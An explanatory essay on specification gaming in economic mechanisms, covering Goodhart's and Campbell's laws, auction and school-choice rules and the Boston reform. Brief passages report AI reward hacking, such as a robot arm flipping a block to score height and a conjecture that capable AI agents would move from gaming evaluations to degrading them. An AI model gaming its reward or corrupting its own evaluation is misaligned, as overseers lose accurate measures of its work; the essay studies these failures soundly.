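# Specification gaming in mechanism design: how participants exploit the gap between a rule and its purpose

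## Mechanisms, measures and the gaps between rule and purpose

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns the choices of several people into an outcome. Auctions, voting systems, school admissions procedures, tax codes and bonus schemes are all mechanisms. The designer, who may be a regulator, an employer, an auctioneer or a programmer, writes the rules to get a certain result. The participants have their own aims and usually know things the designer does not. Sometimes they find a way to follow every rule without producing the result the designer wanted. Computer scientists call this specification gaming. Economists and sociologists described much of it decades earlier, and the best-known description, Goodhart's law, came out of British monetary policy in the 1970s.

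### The parts of a mechanism

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the formal definition of a mechanism in 1960. As the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) summarises it, participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message may be a bid, a ballot or a ranked list of schools; in a workplace it is whatever the employer can record of the work. Formally, participant i knows something private, such as a value v_i, and picks an action a_i from a permitted set A_i. The rule then maps the whole list of actions (a_1, ..., a_n) to an outcome and a payment for each participant. The designer controls the permitted sets and the map, but the participants hold the values and make the choices. This makes design difficult, since an auctioneer who knew what a painting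 was worth to each buyer could simply give it to the one who valued it most.

The sealed-bid second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, shows how a well-chosen rule can remove the incentive to bid dishonestly. Each bidder submits one secret bid, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 7. If both bid their values, Ana wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. If she bid 8 or 12 instead, she would still win and pay 7. But if Ben happened to bid 11, a bid of 12 would make her pay 11 for something worth 10 to her. A bid of 6 would lose her the item and the gain of 3. Ben cannot profit from a false bid either, because to win he has to bid above 10, and then he pays 10 for an item he values at 7.

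Let p be the highest bid among Ana's rivals. She gains 10 − p if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she wants to win when p is below 10 and lose when it is above 10. A bid of exactly 10 does that in every case. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, say this works because a winner's own bid affects only whether she wins, never what she pays. The argument holds whatever Ben does and whatever his reasons. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. In an ordinary first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, Ana would gain nothing by bidding 10 and would have to guess how far below 10 she could bid and still win.

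In other settings, participants can gain by misreporting their values. The Nobel Prize account gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter may want to buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika does better by naming slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because the sales she loses would have earned her almost nothing and she gets a better price on the rest. Peter gains by offering slightly less than it is worth to him for the same reason. When each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best they can do is trade only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter, so some sales that would have helped both of them never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can make all of those sales happen.

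### What counts as gaming

Erika does some harm by inflating her price, but a designer who chose the halfway rule could work out beforehand how much she would inflate it and take that into account when judging the rule.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They were writing at the AI laboratory DeepMind and had collected around 60 examples from AI research. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

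When the participants are people, gaming has to be distinguished from breaking the rules. A loophole is an action that the rules permit but that the designer would have ruled out if they had foreseen it. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, an economic model of how contracts change over time, point out that an employer cannot deter such actions by punishment, because they do not violate the contract. Real cases often mix gaming with rule-breaking, as one of their own examples does. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only when earnings rose on the year before, and they responded by manipulating the timing of shipments, falsifying dates on invoices and booking expenses in the wrong period. Sending a shipment out a month early is gaming, whereas putting a false date on an invoice is fraud, which was already prohibited.

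Ordinary self-interest is not gaming either. A salesperson who sells more because of a commission is doing what the commission was meant to encourage. Jehiel and Newman also exclude cheating that an employer foresees and tolerates because stopping it would cost too much. Surprising behavior is not necessarily gaming. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert players, but it was the kind of play AlphaGo's designers wanted.

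The same act can be gaming under one set of rules and cheating under another. Krakovna and colleagues give copying a classmate's homework as an everyday example of gaming, which it is if the rule only rewards correct answers. But if the teacher forbids copying, as most do, it is cheating.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Much gaming happens when the designer cannot observe what matters and rewards a numerical proxy instead. People now tend to call any failure of such a proxy Goodhart's law, but the name covers at least three separate statements.

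Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a monetary economist. The Bank asked him to estimate how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for ending its direct controls on bank lending, because a stable relationship would let it steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and the broad money total, £M3, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, under which banks competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and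 depositing it again. The equation for the narrow total, M1, kept working. In other countries, too, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the total that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart turned that observation into a joking footnote: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the original in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and distinguish several failures that now go by its name. They suspect that increasingly broad readings have made the term ambiguous. Goodhart's original claim concerns only correlations and does not imply wrongdoing; most of the banks in 1972 were simply competing for business.

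Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, stated two "pessimistic laws" in a 1976 paper, reprinted in the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation* as Campbell (2011). "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, as an example of both. Some departments raised the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case, which made the figure unreliable. Plea bargaining did worse damage, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, including, in the view of the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, many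 that he had not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago is still a good one. People trusted the census and suspected the votes, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anything had depended on the census.

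The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea came from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, who had already extended Goodhart's law to every measure that becomes a target. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone comes to expect one.

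These statements support different conclusions. The kind of correlation Goodhart described can fail without any gaming. Campbell claimed that the trouble grows with the use of the indicator, and that the activity itself gets worse along with the number. Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences don't include that second harm. Strathern's version has no qualifications and is too strong if taken literally, because a measure can lose only part of its usefulness. Even £M3 kept some, since it surged and fell back in the early 1970s before inflation did the same, and most British monetarists took this as confirmation that broad money was the total to watch.

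### Measure gaps, rule gaps and model gaps

Since loopholes arise in different ways, it helps to sort them by what the designer got wrong.

A measure gap is the difference between what the rules reward and what the designer wants. Jehiel and Newman retell the case of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that fitted counters to its typewriters and paid its typists by the keystroke. One typist was soon earning much more than the others because she ate lunch at her desk with one hand and hit the most convenient key as fast as she could with the other. The measure gap was between keystrokes, which the company paid for, and typed documents, which it wanted. Her manipulation cost, meaning what a participant must spend to move a measure without changing the thing measured, was the effort of pressing a key while she ate. Lincoln Electric replaced the scheme with fixed wages and close supervision.

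A rule gap is the difference between what the written rules permit and what the designer meant to permit. A rule can have a gap even if it doesn't involve a numerical measure. For example, when California passed a law requiring motorcyclists to "wear helmets", riders strapped helmets to their arms. In response, the state rewrote its vehicle code to require that the helmet be on the rider's head, with the straps fastened, and sized to fit without sliding around.

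The line between a measure gap and a rule gap is not sharp, since Lincoln Electric could also have tried redrafting its rule to pay only for keystrokes that belonged to an assigned document. The difference is in how much redrafting achieves. Requiring the helmet to be worn on the head gives the legislature more or less what it wanted, but a tighter keystroke rule would still pay for length, so a typist could pad the document.

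Some cases have both faults. In Texarkana, as Campbell recounts, outside contractors were paid to give extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind, and the amount depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. A ban on teaching the actual questions would have fixed the wording, but pay would still have depended on the score. The ban also would not have settled whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests, which people were still debating when Campbell wrote.

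A model gap is the difference between the participants the designer assumed and the real ones, who may collude, use several identities or have options that nobody foresaw. Vickrey's second-price auction is clearly worded and charges what it is supposed to charge, but the proof that honest bidding is safe assumes that each bidder acts alone. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben, and they agree beforehand that Ana will bid 10 and Ben will bid zero. Ana wins, and the price drops from 7 to nothing. If she then passes 3 to Ben, she gains 7 instead of the 3 she would have gained from honest bidding, and he gains 3 instead of nothing. Ben has no reason to double-cross her in the auction, because to win he would have to bid above 10 and pay 10, which is more than the item is worth to him. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows more generally that a cartel that cannot control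 its members' bids can still remove all competition among them at a second-price auction, though not at a first-price one. In a first-price auction Ana would have to bid low to profit from the deal, and Ben could then outbid her cheaply.

How much harm the deal does depends on the auction's purpose. Ana still gets the item and values it more than Ben does, so a government that only wanted it to go to the person who values it most loses revenue but achieves its aim. The deal defeats the purpose of a private seller, who held the auction to get a high price. Many such agreements are also illegal. They are both gaming and rule-breaking, because each bid follows the auction's rules but the agreement behind the bids breaks competition law.

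Secret agreements are only one way participants can differ from what the designer assumed. One bidder may bid under several names, which Ausubel and Milgrom count among the weaknesses of Vickrey's design when several items are on sale. The seller may also plant a false bid; one of 9 would have cost Ana another 2. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. They remark that such assumptions are mostly details that never occurred to the designer. Even a careful reading of the rules would not reveal the fault, because it lies in the designer's assumptions and not in the text.

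People who study these failures disagree about the remedy. Some want rules that make honesty in each participant's interest, as Vickrey's auction does for a bidder acting alone. Some expect manipulation and try to predict it and correct for it. Others would make rewards weaker and less predictable, so that participants gain less from gaming them. Still others would have courts and regulators enforce a rule's purpose where its wording falls short, though opponents argue that the rules as written should bind everyone, including the designer. The disagreement depends largely on three questions: whether anyone can tell a gamed result from a real one, whether repeated repair ever closes the loopholes, and whether more capable participants, including AI systems, widen the gap between rule and purpose.

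## Goodhart's law when the people measured can respond

The sensible remedy depends on how the measure failed, and a measure can fail even when nobody is trying to beat it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four variants. In their set-up, the designer cares about a goal, G, but sees only a measure of it, M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold.

The regressional variant requires only noise in the measure. If M equals G plus a random error, the highest scorers tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that the few best players are unlikely to also be the very tallest. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is not Goodhart's law at all, since taller players are still better on average and height is no worse a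 guide than before. The objection to the name is fair, but the noise still matters because participants can add to it.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds. Some wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so storm damage forecasts based on their readings are wrong for the worst storms. In the causal variant, the designer's own action breaks the link. If a company fills a valley with turbines because wind readings there were high, the turbines slow the wind. This can happen even if the company understood the wind perfectly beforehand.

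In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, the link between a measure and its purpose breaks down because another party is pursuing a goal of its own. When colleges choose applicants by their school grades, for example, pupils have a reason to take easier classes, where high grades take less work. Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversarial failures as working through the other three variants: a participant can make the noise worse, push the measure into an extreme range or interfere with its causes. The difference is that the participant will look for another way if the designer blocks one.

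Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases by the source of the participant's motive. They use the name Campbell's law for cases where the participant already has a goal and uses the designer's measure to reach it, and cobra effects for cases where the designer's reward creates the motive.

### Using the designer's own selection

In the Campbell's-law model, the designer's measure is M = G + X, where G is the designer's goal and X is a feature that raises the score but is unrelated to that goal. The participant has its own goal, H, and acts after seeing which measure the designer has chosen. It selects for high values of H times X.

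Suppose a ministry wants to fund useful building projects, but scores each one by adding its usefulness to how good its drawings look. Usefulness, looks and profit are each either +1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common. A contractor that helps draw up the shortlist wants projects it can build at a profit, so it lists only those that are both profitable and attractive, or neither. Half of the listed projects are profitable, the same share as before, so an inspector who checked that share would find no favouritism. The ministry then funds the projects with the top score of 2, which are useful and attractive. Every attractive project on the list is also profitable, so all the funded projects are profitable, compared with half without the shortlist.

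The contractor's rule is worthless to it until the ministry selects. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a normally distributed X: over the full set of options, the correlation between H and H times X is zero, and it becomes positive among the options that the designer picks. (Strictly, this requires X to average zero.)

The ministry loses nothing in the small version, because the projects it funds are still useful, but it loses when looks and profit vary by degrees. Their product is then largest where X is far from zero in either direction, so the shortlist contains more extreme values of X than the full set, and a high score on it is weaker evidence of usefulness.

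Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how some electricity markets set output and prices by an optimisation procedure with known criteria. A company that owns plants or power lines can time its maintenance so that the procedure produces prices in its favour. Enron did this, legally in Manheim's account. It only had to know how the market would react to its maintenance schedule, even though no one rewarded it directly for the schedule.

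### When the reward supplies the motive

In the cobra model, the participant starts with a goal H. The designer adds a reward for the measure M, so the participant now pursues H + M. The participant then finds a cause of M, Y, that the designer never considered because it had always been constant or out of sight. By changing Y, the participant raises M without advancing the designer's goal G.

In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Before the announcement, hardly anybody asked questions just for the sake of asking, so the teacher had no reason to consider that they might. Once questions earn marks, students ask questions that get in the way of learning.

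Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for a non-causal version, in which the participant changes no hidden cause but selects more strongly on M. For instance, a school funded according to its average mark could admit only children who already test well.

The name comes from a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves call it "supposed", and it is doubtful history. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story through newspapers and government files. The bounties were real. Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 that March to 425,057 a year later. By May 1873 the government had paid out £15,728, and that month it halved the rate and restricted it to cobras.

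That September, a newspaper reported that some people allegedly bred cobras for the reward, but added that so much of the land was wild that there seemed no limit to the snakes they could catch instead. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding them", but cited no case. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding was "highly improbable". Its secretary thought the rumour came from villagers who collected snakes' eggs and hatched them to see whether the young were venomous. The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" only in 2001. Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It rescues snakes and wants the term retired, so it is not neutral, but it quotes dated documents.

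Better evidence for the mechanism comes from two Russian chemical plants. Under a scheme attached to the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases with a very strong warming effect, and the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports a 2015 finding by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss that one plant's waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2% of its output of the useful gas before the credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Output of the useful products did not rise to match the waste. Schneider estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits.

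In the model, Y is the ratio of waste to product. The ratio had been low, and the scheme in effect relied on it staying low. A designer can remove this kind of motive by withdrawing the reward, but that would not have stopped the contractor with the shortlist, who was never paid for the score.

### How much a high score is worth

A small calculation shows how much gaming damages a measure, and why some gaming does not damage a ranking. Suppose that quality among candidates has mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate's score is quality plus an independent term with mean 0 and variance v, and both are normally distributed. The scores then have variance 1 + v, and quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + v) of it. On average, quality accounts for the same share of any candidate's distance from the mean, so a candidate who scores 2 has an expected quality of 2/(1 + v).

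If the unrelated term is ordinary luck with a variance of 1, the candidate's expected quality is 1, half the score, and the rest is probably luck. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which nobody is gaming the score.

Now suppose that every candidate learns the same trick, which adds 5 points to their score without changing their quality. The candidate who scored 2 now scores 7, but the average has risen from 0 to 5, so that candidate is still 2 points above it. The ranking doesn't change, and a designer who knows the new average makes the same estimate of quality as before. Uniform inflation does harm in other ways. With a fixed pass mark of 2, about 8% of candidates passed before the trick and about 98% pass now. If the trick takes time or money, everyone also spends it without moving up the ranking.

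The ranking becomes less accurate when candidates differ in how well they game. Suppose luck still has a variance of 1, and gaming adds boosts that have a variance of 2 and are unrelated to luck or quality. Then v is 3, and a candidate who scores 2 above the new average has an expected quality of only 0.5. Attempts to correct for manipulation start from the fact that a designer who knew v could discount the scores accordingly. But if the same discount applied to everyone, the designer still couldn't tell which of two candidates with the same score is better.

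The stakes also affect v. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that behaviour for show. As the stakes rise, what people do reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behaviour. They also find that showing the same behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for those already watching. An exam used by one school could become less informative for that school once employers start asking for the result.

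### When further selection is useless, harmful or safe

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens as a designer selects ever more narrowly on a measure. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, as in the example above, and assume at first that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They then examine the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers only. They call it the weak form of Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to around zero, which makes further selection useless, and the strong form when it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

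The form depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. With normal distributions, which have thin tails, the correlation among the top scorers fades very slowly as the designer raises the bar. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, then by their formula a designer can select down to roughly the top one in 50 billion before the correlation is lost. If the discrepancy is exponential and the goal has a fixed maximum, average quality rises for a while and then stays level however high the designer sets the bar.

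A power law has a thick tail, meaning that huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. When the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a power law and the goal has a maximum, the strong form of Goodhart's law appears. Suppose a candidate's score is their quality plus an error, the passing score is 10, and errors above a given value average 1.5 times that value. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, so those who pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those who pass have an average score of 15. Among candidates who pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

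In this case, as the bar rises, average quality climbs and then falls sharply to what it would have been with no selection, but no lower.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies. At a correlation of 0.99, choosing more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and at 0.9 the limit is the top 49%. The rule does not hold in one of their own cases, where the goal also follows a power law and the strong form appears only when the designer selects about one option in four million.

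Goodhart's law can also fail entirely. If the goal has a thicker tail than the discrepancy, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, and the measure works best when selection is strictest. In a field where a few people are a hundred times as productive as the rest, an enormous score most likely belongs to one of them.

So a designer would like to know the tails beforehand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this is impossible for general-purpose AI systems, because the discrepancy may grow along any of the many dimensions the measure omits. It treats the strong form as a plausible default and concludes that developers should limit how hard they optimise. The argument supports caution, but it doesn't show that the tails are thick.

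Feedback from the people measured is one possible source of thick tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated this drift, though its overall correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The version with the highest measured score had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. The simulation shows how a measure can correlate well with a goal overall and still be useless for picking the best option, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang invented the parameters and do not offer it as compelling evidence about real systems.

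### When gaming and quality go together

Independence is a questionable assumption when people can respond, because weak candidates may have the most reason to game the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and defines the forms of the law by the value of the goal as well as its correlation with the measure. In the strong form, the goal now falls to its minimum, while in the weak form it stays below its maximum. The paper adds a benign form, in which the correlation disappears among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising. The normal case, which the 2024 paper classed as a very weak Goodhart's law, is benign under the new definitions.

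For normal distributions, they find that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy does not change this, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The expected goal is then roughly the bar times (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is their covariance. The covariance is positive when better candidates also have larger discrepancies. Setting a = 1, b = v and c = 0 gives the factor 1/(1 + v) from the earlier example.

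When skill at gaming raised v to 3, the discrepancy varied more than quality did. The proviso then matters, because the same fraction gives very different answers depending on who games. If better candidates game somewhat more, with c = 1, a score of 2 implies an expected quality of about 0.67 instead of 0.5. With c = −1, the score carries no information about quality. With c = −1.5, a candidate who scores 2 has an expected quality of −1, so a high score is a reason to reject. This can happen even without thick tails if weaker candidates game sufficiently harder than stronger ones.

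In their other case, the discrepancy is thick-tailed and its large values go with low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal towards its minimum. A thicker tail makes the outcome worse when the discrepancy is independent of the goal, but here the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. Doubling the bar for selection cuts the expected goal to a quarter under one power law and to an eighth under the next thinner one. This single constructed example shows that a designer who knows the tails, but not how the discrepancy depends on the goal, can still misjudge the effect of selection. It doesn't show that thin tails are dangerous in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial participants, who would choose their discrepancies on purpose, to future work.

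### Failures that take several participants

The discussion so far treats participants one at a time or as a crowd with fixed habits. Manheim describes five failures that arise from interactions between participants, two of which can occur without bad intentions.

He calls one such failure accidental steering, in which several participants each push a system by a safe amount but together push it past a threshold that none of them can see. Fishing fleets in different regions may each take a catch that looks sustainable locally while the whole fish population collapses. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

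Coordination failure can happen even when everybody wants the same thing. In Manheim's model, participants bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Suppose two laboratories with 10 units of money each compete for a grant. If both spend 1 unit on the application, they split the grant equally and each has 9 left for research. If both spend 4, they still split it equally, but each has only 6 left. Neither can safely cut back alone, because its share would shrink. Manheim notes that seeking grants sometimes takes enough effort to cause a net loss.

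Unlike these two, adversarial optimisation is gaming in the sense of exploiting a loophole, though the damage to the designer's purpose can look the same from outside in all three cases. One participant learns how another makes its decisions and steers it into the situations it handles worst. This is the Campbell's-law model with a rival in place of the designer. For example, some traders make genuine trades that start a price movement, to draw in automated rivals they can then exploit.

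Participants can also tamper with the evidence. Traders who place orders they mean to cancel are sending false signals, which is illegal. A seller can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from writing real ones. This kind of filtering is harder to catch because every review that appears is genuine.

In what Manheim calls goal co-option, the opponent controls the system the victim relies on and directly changes its scoring rule, data or output. Much of this is intrusion that existing rules already forbid. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that AI agents above some level of capability would move from gaming within a fixed evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They call these the Goodhart regime and the Campbell regime, and have only a partial formal analysis of the transition. People need no unusual ability to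 degrade an evaluation. The police departments in Campbell's paper did so by leaving complaints out of the records used to calculate their own clearance rates.

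## The case for rules under which honesty pays

Classical mechanism design treats gaming as a fault in the rules. On this view, the Lincoln Electric typist who hit one key through her lunch break was responding sensibly to a bad pay scheme, and the company was right to replace it. A designer should work out how self-interested people will act under each possible set of rules, then choose one that makes the intended behaviour each participant's best choice. Hurwicz named this property incentive compatibility in 1972.

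Rules that make honesty the best strategy are attractive because nobody has to detect manipulation. A regulator who corrects for manipulation must estimate how much of it there is, and a court that enforces a rule's purpose must decide what the purpose was. An auctioneer who runs a second-price sale for bidders acting alone needs to do neither, because bidders gain nothing by bidding falsely. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, recommend the same approach for AI systems that delegate tasks to other AI systems.

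### The revelation principle

A mechanism can ask for any kind of message and respond to it in any way, so a designer could never examine every candidate. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which participants only report their private information. If any mechanism produces a certain outcome when all participants play their best strategies, then some direct mechanism produces the same outcome when everyone reports honestly, and honest reporting is a best strategy in it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) credits the first version to the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973. By 1979 several economists, including Myerson, had extended it to settings where each participant does best on average, given what the others are doing.

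A first-price auction shows why the revelation principle holds. Ana and Ben each know their own value for the item, and each knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. If Ben bids half his value, Ana does best to bid half of hers, so with a value of 10 she bids 5. Suppose the auctioneer instead asks for their values and bids half of each value for them. If Ana reported 8, the auctioneer would bid 4 for her, which would serve her worse than a bid of 5, just as in the original auction. She therefore reports her true value of 10, because the auctioneer already halves it for her.

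The same construction works for any mechanism whose participants' strategies the designer can predict, which is why the programme seems so general. No more elaborate procedure can achieve anything that an honest direct mechanism cannot, so a designer can consider only the honest direct ones. The principle can also help prove that a goal is out of reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to rule out honest direct mechanisms to show that no voluntary procedure could complete every worthwhile piano sale between Erika and Peter.

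However, honesty is less secure in the converted auction than in Vickrey's. Ana should report 10 only if Ben is honest too and she is right about his likely values, whereas in a second-price auction she can ignore Ben altogether. The conversion doesn't improve the outcome either, so a mechanism that gave the painting to the wrong person will still do so.

Participants may also have more than one way to respond. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes two participants who each privately hold a 0 or a 1, and whose payoffs are highest when both tell the truth or both lie. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone, but so is lying, and the designer may do much worse if both lie. She could add a message that gives a higher payoff than lying but, once nobody lies, a lower payoff than telling the truth. Only the honest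 equilibrium would survive, but the mechanism would no longer be direct, because participants could send something other than a 0 or a 1. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that participants will settle on the equilibrium she likes best.

Whitmeyer shows that a designer who can charge and pay participants without limit can adjust the payments so that truth-telling is the only equilibrium, and come as close as she likes to the result she wanted. This is some help to an auctioneer, but not to a school district, which can't fine families for the way they rank schools.

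### Three students and three schools

Many American cities assign public school places centrally, using families' rankings of the schools. Each school also has a priority order for students, which may depend on where a child lives, whether a sibling attends and a lottery number.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C, and student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3. School B gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3.

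Boston used a rule that economists call immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism. Each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, and admits them permanently, in priority order, until it is full. Students left over then try their second choices, and so on. If everyone is honest, students 1 and 2 apply to A, which takes student 1, and student 3 gets B. Student 2 then applies to B, but it is already full, so student 2 ends up at C despite having the highest priority at B. If student 2 had lied and ranked B first, B would have taken student 2 over student 3, and student 2 would have gotten their second choice instead of their third.

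Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, schools by contrast accept students only provisionally until the end. Students 1 and 2 again apply to A, which holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which rejects student 3 because student 2 has higher priority. Student 3 applies to A, where student 1 has higher priority, and ends up at C, while student 2, who ranked the schools honestly, keeps the seat at B.

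The final assignment is the same as when student 2 games the Boston rule, but student 2 no longer has to predict what other students will do. To game the Boston rule, student 2 has to guess that A is out of reach. If student 1 had put B first, A would have been free, and student 2 would have missed the chance by playing safe. Under deferred acceptance, applying to A first doesn't hurt student 2's chances at B, because B will consider student 2 on the same terms after a rejection from A. *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) credits Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982 with the general proof that honesty is every student's best strategy, whatever the others report.

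Student 3, who got B under the Boston rule without gaming it, is worse off after the change. A strategy-proof rule adds no seats at B, so its advocates have to argue that student 2 had a better claim to one than student 3.

### Why Boston changed its rule

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) describe how Boston came to drop immediate acceptance. They are advocates, since they had proposed the change, but the school department supplied the data and pressed them to use it to prove their case.

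Boston's school officials and parents knew that families gamed the system. The city's 2004 guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the West Zone advised its members to rank a popular school first and a less popular, "safe" one second. When the economists first met with officials, they asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every nearby family ranked it first. The officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

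The lists reflect the same calculation. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Those 45 wasted their second choice, because a school with more first-choice applicants than seats fills up with those applicants. In 2001–02, 2,910 of the 15,135 students in the study (19%) put two such schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 received no assignment, and 63 of them would have got a school on their list if they had left out their second choice.

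Sixty-three is a small number, but it is a minimum, because the economists could not know which schools families really preferred and so counted only one kind of mistake, which is visible in the lists. For the same reason, they could not measure how much families as a whole would gain from the change.

The old rule also made the share of students who received their stated first choice a misleading measure of success. That share was between 77% and 86%, depending on the grade, partly because some families had stopped listing schools they expected to miss. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the same elementary-school lists through each rule, 77.9% of students got their stated first choice under immediate acceptance and 73.7% under deferred acceptance. A city that compared the rules by this figure would have kept immediate acceptance, which encouraged families to misstate their first choice.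 Officials had also used the lists to judge which schools were popular, and wanted figures they could trust.

In a May 2005 memo, Boston's school superintendent, Thomas Payzant, wrote that the most compelling reason for change was that families could list their true choices without endangering their chances. He added that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" because it reduces the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The School Committee voted for deferred acceptance in mid-2005. Sönmez, one of the economists involved, points out in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) that Hurwicz's theory treats honesty as a means, so it gives no reason to object if a designer can reach the same outcome through lies. Boston's officials, however, valued honest reporting for its own sake, as a matter of fairness. Officials in England and Chicago made nearly identical reforms within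 a few years, without guidance from economists.

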